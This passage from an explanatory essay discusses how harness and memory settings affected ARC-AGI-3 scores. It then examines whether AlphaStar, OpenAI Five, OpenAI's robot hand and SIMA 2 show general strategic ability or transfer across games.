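In 2026 researchers had a similar argument about a test that has no clock and requires no skill with a mouse. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests for AI. The games come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. A machine's score on each level depends on how many actions it needs compared with a typical person who completed that level. If the person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the machine scores (10/100)², or 1%.

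Much of the dispute was about the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do in a test. ARC Prize first announced that its official scores would not use one, and that every model would receive the same short prompt. It wanted to treat a model like a person who walks into the test centre knowing nothing about the games. It had also seen a harness raise the score of one model, Opus 4.6, from 0% to 97.1% in one game. Researchers had designed that harness after studying other games in the collection. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without it, so the help did not carry over reliably.

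Even without a special harness, some software had to control what a model retained between moves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A human player in the same position would forget every thought after each move and have only a record of recent moves and some brief notes.

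OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised long conversations instead of cutting off the beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were built for the test or contained knowledge of its format, but considered general settings acceptable if every customer could use them. He admitted that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

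ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in both ways and published the results together on 3 September 2026. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long conversations. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, covers a set of games that ARC Prize does not publish. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

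| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models from different companies. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage made the same comparison. Astra's Standard score was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

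TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. The harness made a bigger difference than the reasoning setting, since Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. But the adapter contained no solutions to the games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same kind of memory features, though on a different set of games, so most of the gap between the two probably came from the models themselves.

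Canaan and colleagues discuss a philosophical view of the mind on which it makes little difference whether a resource such as memory is inside or outside a system. On that view, the software that stores Astra's reasoning is part of the test-taker. They also describe an extreme case of the argument, in which a "human" player lets the opponent's own program choose every move. Chollet's rule does not go nearly that far, because it allows general memory but forbids help written for the particular test.

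For a comparison with people, as opposed to one between companies, it matters that the human testers remembered their own reasoning. In that respect, the Provider Adapter treats Astra more like a person than the Standard harness does. ARC Prize also used the adapter for its comparison with people, in which Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, describing this result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He doesn't name the harness in the quoted remark.

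Even then, the machine cost more than the person. If ARC Prize's total bill covered all 55 games in the set, the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, compared with less than $18 for a human tester.

ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. In a comparison with people, that harness handicaps the machine by removing a kind of memory that people have. A high score would be strong evidence of ability, but a low one could come from the missing memory. Astra's near-perfect scores with the Provider Adapter suggest that the missing memory accounts for most of the points it lost with the Standard harness.

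## What do such wins show about general strategic ability?

Fair conditions make a win easier to interpret, but they don't show how far the winner's ability extends. A program might beat a professional because it can plan well in all sorts of situations, or because it has skills that work in only one game. The disputes about the three systems were partly about strategic generality, the ability to plan well when the situation, opponent or task differs from those in training.

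### Four claims behind the word "general"

People who call a game-playing system general may mean that it plays the whole game, with all its maps, characters and rules. They may mean that it can handle opponents who behave in ways it has never encountered, or that it can apply what it has learned to a different task. Or they may mean only that its training method would work on other tasks, with a new agent trained for each one. These claims are largely independent. A program could play StarCraft well on any map and against anyone, yet be unable to play Dota, even if its training method would work for both.

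DeepMind made three of the four claims about AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar reached the top league "without simplification of the game", that its main agents "grew increasingly robust" to unfamiliar strategies, and that its techniques are "widely applicable". They do not claim that AlphaStar itself could do anything except play StarCraft.

OpenAI did not claim that OpenAI Five played all of Dota 2. Berner and colleagues concede that beating the world champions "does not prove a broad understanding" of what human players might try, which is why they opened the program to the public. Their boldest claim is about the method, which they hypothesise can solve "any zero-sum two-team continuous environment" that researchers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. (In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss.) OpenAI was vaguer in its first announcement,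 where it hoped that "systems" able to solve complex games would be highly general. "Systems" could mean the trained agents or the way OpenAI trained them.

The robot hand's skill transferred from a simulator to the real world, but the task stayed the same. Neither laboratory claimed that an agent could use strategic skill learned in one game to play another.

### The sceptic's argument

The complaints about fairness are often part of a larger argument about progress in AI. It has three steps:

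1. Speed, a restricted game or a hand-written solver explains the win.
2. So the win is no evidence that the system can plan.
3. So the win is no evidence of progress towards general agents.

Speed probably did decide AlphaStar's games against MaNa, but those wins can still be evidence of strategic ability, because a win can have more than one cause. As Irpan put it, "APM [actions per minute] is nothing without a strategy behind it". Earlier programs were much faster than AlphaStar but played far below professional level. If AlphaStar needed both speed and good decisions to win, the win is evidence of both. For the October version, the claim that speed decided the games is itself weak, because halving the speed limit in DeepMind's ablation made almost no difference.

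Restrictions explain much less of OpenAI Five's win over OG, because both teams chose from the same 17 heroes. The program had practised that version of the game and OG had not, so the restriction may have helped it somewhat. But a team still has to plan with 17 heroes, so the small pool mainly limits how much of Dota the result covers.

The argument works best against the Rubik's cube result, at least up to the second step. Kociemba's algorithm planned the solution, so the result is not evidence that the neural networks could plan one. The third step fails because a general-purpose robot would also have to handle objects, and the robot hand was progress on that problem.

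Irpan thought some complaints about AlphaStar were fair, but he also saw a familiar habit in them. Whenever a program does something new, people say the task doesn't require intelligence after all, or point to something inhuman in how the program does it. They discounted the first chess programs, for example, because those programs relied on enormous searches and a lot of human knowledge. But they had a point, since a program that could beat anyone at chess still couldn't do much else.

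A better sceptical argument, which doesn't depend on speed, comes from *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), a post by orthonormal on the online forum LessWrong. (RL is reinforcement learning, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that could do nearly any intellectual task a person can.) Orthonormal praises DeepMind for getting reinforcement learning to work in such a huge game and calls AlphaStar's unit control fantastic, but says that AlphaStar hardly does "the 'strategy' part of real-time strategy". Each race had a few solid plans, and the replays showed little sign that AlphaStar changed them in response to its opponent.

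According to orthonormal, the agents lacked causal reasoning. A person can think, "If I do this, my opponent can do that, so I had better do something else." AlphaStar's league needed much more computation to get the same result. Some agent had to discover the reply and win with it, and training then gradually changed the agents that kept losing. To cover as many possibilities as people can consider, the league might need more computation than even DeepMind could provide.

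The post's best example is about buildings. The position of one building hardly matters, but the whole layout determines how units can move and how well they can defend. In one game, AlphaStar surrounded its new units with its own factories. Terran factories can lift off the ground, so it could simply have moved one. Instead, it destroyed a factory and began rebuilding it before the units could get out. (This game apparently came from the version DeepMind tested halfway through training.)

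According to the post, one weakness also led to another. AlphaStar's Zerg agents attacked early because they had not learned to play long games well, so the Terran and Protoss agents never practised against a strong late-game Zerg and did worse against human Zerg players than against other races. This is plausible, but the ladder results can't do much to confirm it, because each final agent played only 30 games, divided among three opposing races. Vinyals and colleagues warn that the data for each race are limited.

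Korzekwa and Liu also found odd mistakes and repetitive plans. These observations are good evidence that AlphaStar was much weaker at adapting its strategy than at carrying it out, but they don't prove that it had no causal reasoning. An agent that responds sensibly to a situation it has never faced must have learned more than a list of replies, and AlphaStar got better during training at beating strategies that DeepMind had kept out of the league. The disagreement is about how far its good responses extended beyond what the league had tried, and DeepMind tested it against only 17 held-out strategies.

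### Where did AlphaStar's strategies come from?

AlphaStar first learned by copying people, and this worked better than some researchers expected. In theory, small errors should ruin an agent that copies, because each mistake takes it into a situation that people seldom get into, where it has fewer examples to follow and is more likely to make another. If the agent has a small chance ε of making a mistake at each step, the total error over T steps can grow in proportion to εT² instead of εT, so a game twice as long can have four times as much error.

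Irpan writes in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* that he had not expected imitation to work at all, because a game involves thousands of decisions. He suggests that a large collection of games by players of different abilities might include many bad positions and examples of how to recover from them. DeepMind trained the network for the *Nature* version on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then on 16,000 games won by very strong players.

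DeepMind kept using human games during reinforcement learning. It penalized each agent when its choices differed too much from those of the agent trained only to imitate people. In some training games, a main agent also earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. The strategy consisted of the first 20 units and buildings the person had made and a summary of what they had used over the whole game. On the ladder, AlphaStar was given no such strategy and chose its own.

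Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human data mattered. They ran this ablation in the same simplified setting as their speed-limit test.

| Use of human data | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
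| The same, plus strategies from human games | 1,540 |

An agent trained without human data scored below StarCraft II's "Very Easy" computer opponent, which scored 418 on this scale. An agent that only copied people scored well above the game's strongest ordinary computer opponent.

More surprisingly, reinforcement learning added little when it merely started from imitation. The gain was 84 points, enough for the agent to win only slightly more than half its games against one trained by imitation alone. Adding the penalty, which kept pulling the agent towards human play, raised the score by another 380 points. So in this test, human games helped the agents throughout training, not just at the start.

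Vinyals and colleagues explain this in much the same way that Choi explained why agents seldom discover Banshee attacks. The first clumsy attempts at a new strategy lose games, so training discourages further attempts. Human games show the agent that the strategy can work, and the extra reward makes it keep trying.

The result supports the sceptics' view that AlphaStar's variety of openings is poor evidence that it could invent strategies, because people supplied much of its strategic repertoire. But copying alone does not explain how well it played. On the ladder, the agents that had only imitated people had an average rating of 3,699, while the final agents averaged about 6,050. By Blizzard's formula, a player with that advantage would win almost every game. Reinforcement learning and the league must have greatly improved how AlphaStar chose among human strategies, adjusted them and carried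 them out.

The score of 149 may also understate how well an agent can learn without human data. Each run in the ablation lasted only a couple of days, whereas OpenAI Five trained for 180 days. A much longer run might have done better, though DeepMind doubted it.

### Did OpenAI Five plan ahead?

OpenAI Five is a better test of whether an agent can discover strategy, because it did not learn by copying human games. In June 2018 OpenAI reported that the program often gave up its own safest path across the map in exchange for control of the enemy's. This forced the fighting onto the side that was harder for its opponents to defend. Professionals had adopted the tactic only in the previous few years. Blitz, a commentator and former professional player, said he had played for eight years before a team told him about it.

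OpenAI's researchers helped by choosing the rewards, but they listed none for exchanging one path for another. In a two-against-two version of Dota, an agent also discovered "creep blocking", a way of delaying the computer-controlled soldiers. OpenAI had previously taught this skill with a special reward, but a team member had left this agent training without it while on holiday.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI Five planned in the ordinary sense, by working out what it would do later. An agent can also learn habits that pay off much later without thinking about the future at all. Berner and colleagues have good evidence that OpenAI Five at least learned from distant rewards. They define the horizon, a measure of how far ahead rewards count in training, as

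H = T/(1 − γ),

where T is the length of a step in seconds and γ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces a reward. They took an agent trained with a horizon of three minutes and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate rose with the horizon, up to the longest they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains got smaller.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, who had all worked on OpenAI Five, looked for plans inside its network in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019). As the program plays, it carries a memory, stored as a long list of numbers, from one step to the next. They trained small additional networks, called decoders, to use this memory to predict future events, such as the destruction of a tower. The value a decoder was trained to output was 1 just before an event and smaller the further away the event was, so for a tower that would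 fall in a minute it was about 0.6.

In 1,000 games of self-play, the decoders could often predict the team's next objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and they predicted them earlier for versions with more training. In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second game, they predicted an attack on a tower in OG's base, then dropped the prediction when an enemy hero arrived to defend the tower.

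Raiman and colleagues call this evidence of planning. It is suggestive, but a decoder could succeed without finding a plan. Anybody who sees five heroes walking towards a tower can guess what will happen next, and the memory contains a lot of information about where the heroes are. The researchers could have ruled this out by training another decoder on the visible state of the game and showing that it predicted less well, but they report no such comparison. The decoders also predicted what the *enemy* would destroy, which must be a forecast and not one of OpenAI Five's own plans. Even if the memory did contain a plan, the program may not have used it to choose its actions.

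We can say with more confidence that OpenAI Five acted in ways that paid off minutes later. OpenAI had expected this to require new methods, including hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses among larger goals and then works out the steps for each. But OpenAI Five learned to win while choosing one small action at a time.

### Korzekwa's dilemma

Korzekwa ends his essay on AlphaStar with two possibilities. Either AI can plan over long periods, solve basic problems of game theory, balance competing priorities and develop tactics that work, or some tasks that seem to require these abilities do not require them, "at least not at a high level".

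If AlphaStar can plan, a network trained by reinforcement learning has acquired an ability that many people thought it would lack. If it can't, StarCraft was a worse test of planning than researchers believed when they chose it, and they should be less confident that they can tell which other tasks need planning. A sceptic who thinks AlphaStar can't plan can deny that it is intelligent, but has to expect that programs without much foresight may also succeed at other tasks that seem to need it.

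The evidence supports a mixture of the two. AlphaStar balanced its economy against its army and chose its battles well, so it had at least some of the abilities on Korzekwa's list. But it reached Grandmaster while making blunders that a player with any foresight would avoid. Apparently, a player can be very strong at StarCraft with excellent execution, good plans taken from other people and only a limited ability to change those plans. That would have been hard to know before somebody built such a player.

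Winning more games of StarCraft would do little to distinguish the two possibilities. A better test would be to change the game so that familiar plans stopped working, for instance by altering what several units can do, and then measure how much new practice the agent needed. People can read the new rules and start adjusting before they play.

### Is there a general method?

In a section of their *Nature* paper, Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind argue that their method is general. They say AlphaStar's network could handle any problem whose inputs are images, lists and sets, and that its way of choosing actions would suit any task where an action is a command with several details to fill in. They also say their learning algorithm could apply to any reinforcement learning task, and the league to any game with more than one player.

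They concede that imitation works only where there are many human examples. They also concede that, while other projects could reward an agent for following human strategies, DeepMind had to know StarCraft to decide how to describe a strategy and measure how closely an agent followed it.

These concessions are more serious than they sound, because an agent without human examples scored 149 in the ablation. AlphaStar therefore depended most on the part of the method that uses those examples. The claim in DeepMind's paper that the method would work elsewhere is reasonable, since many of the parts were standard, but the paper applies the whole method to only one game.

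OpenAI did try its method on very different tasks. It trained both OpenAI Five and the robot hand with Rapid, which it described in 2018 as a general-purpose system for reinforcement learning. In Rapid, one group of machines runs many copies of a game or simulator to collect experience. Another group uses that experience to adjust the network, then sends the new version back. The learning algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization, which improves a network in small steps so that one bad update doesn't ruin it.

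The Dota and robotics teams also both varied the conditions during training. In March 2017, OpenAI's first Dota agent could beat scripted programs but played poorly against people. The researchers began to vary the health, speed and starting level of characters during training, and the agent started beating people. Later, when a test player kept beating the agent, they increased the variation and he began to lose. The robotics team was using the same method at the time to prepare its networks for a physical robot hand.

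OpenAI's reuse of its Dota training system for the robot hand is the best evidence in any of the three projects for a general method. Turning a cube isn't a contest between two teams, so the method worked beyond the kind of task covered by Berner and colleagues' later hypothesis. But OpenAI didn't reuse anything its Dota agents had learned. Each project needed its own network, rewards and simulator, and a team of people to design them. The hand also failed most of its attempts at full scrambles, which is a much weaker result than beating the Dota world champions.

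All three systems needed far more practice than the real world could provide. DeepMind ran 16,000 games at once for each of the 12 agents it was training, or 192,000 in total. Vinyals and colleagues compare StarCraft to self-driving cars, robots and personal assistants, which also require quick decisions with incomplete information. But nobody can safely train 192,000 real cars by trial and error, and a simulator accurate enough to replace them may be harder to build than the agent.

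The cost also affects how much progress the results show. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, the reporter and the researcher Mike Cook agree that AlphaStar's significance depends heavily on how much of its success came from ingenuity rather than money. Vinyals compared its computing resources to what many academics use to train image models, and Silver thought a university could probably repeat the work. According to the AlphaStar paper, though, each agent used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days, or 384 chips for all 12 agents. If each new task requires a similar effort, the method may be general in principle but too expensive for most uses.

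### The expected route to general AI

DeepMind and OpenAI both saw games as a step towards general AI. David Silver told Rock Paper Shotgun that DeepMind ultimately wanted to see whether it could match people's intelligence and general ability to learn, starting with games. OpenAI said it would ultimately judge its Dota system by its performance on real tasks. If games were representative of harder problems, agents that mastered a series of complex games might eventually have abilities useful almost anywhere.

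Irpan did not think general AI was close, but he took StarCraft seriously as a sign of progress. In 2016 he told an acquaintance that if DeepMind beat a professional within a year, he would have to substantially revise his views on how fast machine learning was advancing. He expected it to take five to ten years, but it took just under three, which was still too long to meet his test. He then predicted that within another year AlphaStar could beat any professional, with any race and on any maps, if DeepMind added no limit except a camera. Even with a tighter cap on bursts of speed, he thought the chance was over 50%. The October 2019 agents, which were rated below TLO, had not reached that level.

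On the other side, orthonormal argued that AlphaStar was a major advance for reinforcement learning but hardly one for general AI. He called causal reasoning the "biggest known unknown" on the way to general AI and said that known reinforcement learning designs could never produce it. In his view, such an agent could at best learn to act like one that had reasoned, and only after a great deal of trial and error. Marcus made the related objection that the robot hand's skill had not carried over to other objects.

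Fairer matches would not have settled this disagreement. They would have given better evidence of strategic skill within a game, but the agents would have been no more able to play another one. If AlphaStar had beaten every professional with a human's reaction time and a real mouse, it would still have needed up to 200 years of practice, nearly a million human games and a separate agent for each race. OpenAI Five would still have played only Dota, even if it had mastered all 117 heroes.

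Irpan, who was generally impressed by AlphaStar, observed that people pick up a new game easily but take a long time to master it, while reinforcement learning is slow to pick up a game and then masters it relatively easily. DeepMind needed almost three years of research before an agent beat TLO, but only about seven more days of training before one beat MaNa. A general agent has to be good at the first stage, which took almost three years, because it will constantly meet tasks that nobody has prepared it for.

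### Agents that play many games

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a later DeepMind agent that follows instructions in many three-dimensional video games. The team started with a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, which had already learned from a vast amount of text and images. They trained it on recordings of people playing, mixed with some of Gemini's original training data to preserve its ability to reason and talk, and then used reinforcement learning. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, without a data feed like AlphaStar's.

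The researchers trained the agent in seven commercial games and three simpler research environments. It succeeded at about twice as many tasks as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to human players on average, though it was weaker at fighting and gathering resources. To test transfer, they also tried it in games left out of its gameplay training, including ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and Minecraft, where the test had 50 tasks in fighting, mining and crafting. The SIMA Team reports that the agent could do non-trivial tasks in new environments like these.

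Neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five demonstrated this kind of transfer. Much of SIMA 2's transfer probably comes from Gemini. The internet is full of material about Minecraft, so Gemini had learned what things in the game looked like and what they were for before it controlled a character. ASKA is a harder test of transfer because it came out in 2024 and far less has been written about it. Gemini's training also lets SIMA 2 follow instructions unlike those in its gameplay training. When someone told it to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it correctly identified the red one.

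SIMA Team write that earlier agents trained from scratch "largely failed to generalize" beyond their training settings. They cite studies from 2017, so this isn't a finding about AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, but it fits what we know about both. SIMA 2 instead started from a model that already had most of the general knowledge, and training on games taught it to act on that knowledge. This change of approach counts against the expectation that general ability would come mainly from mastering games. GPT-6 Astra, which did so well on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, is also a general-purpose model rather than an agent trained from scratch on one game.

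This approach still uses reinforcement learning. In one experiment, SIMA 2 improved in a new environment without further human examples. One Gemini model generated tasks, another scored SIMA 2's attempts, and SIMA 2 learned from the results. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also improved through their own experience, but people had to define success for them in advance.

We learn much less about strategic ability from SIMA 2. It was tested on separate tasks, such as gathering wood or crafting a tool, some with time limits as short as three seconds. None required it to outplan a skilled opponent over a whole game, which AlphaStar could do, though only in StarCraft. SIMA 2 can, however, do simple things in many games, including some it has never played.
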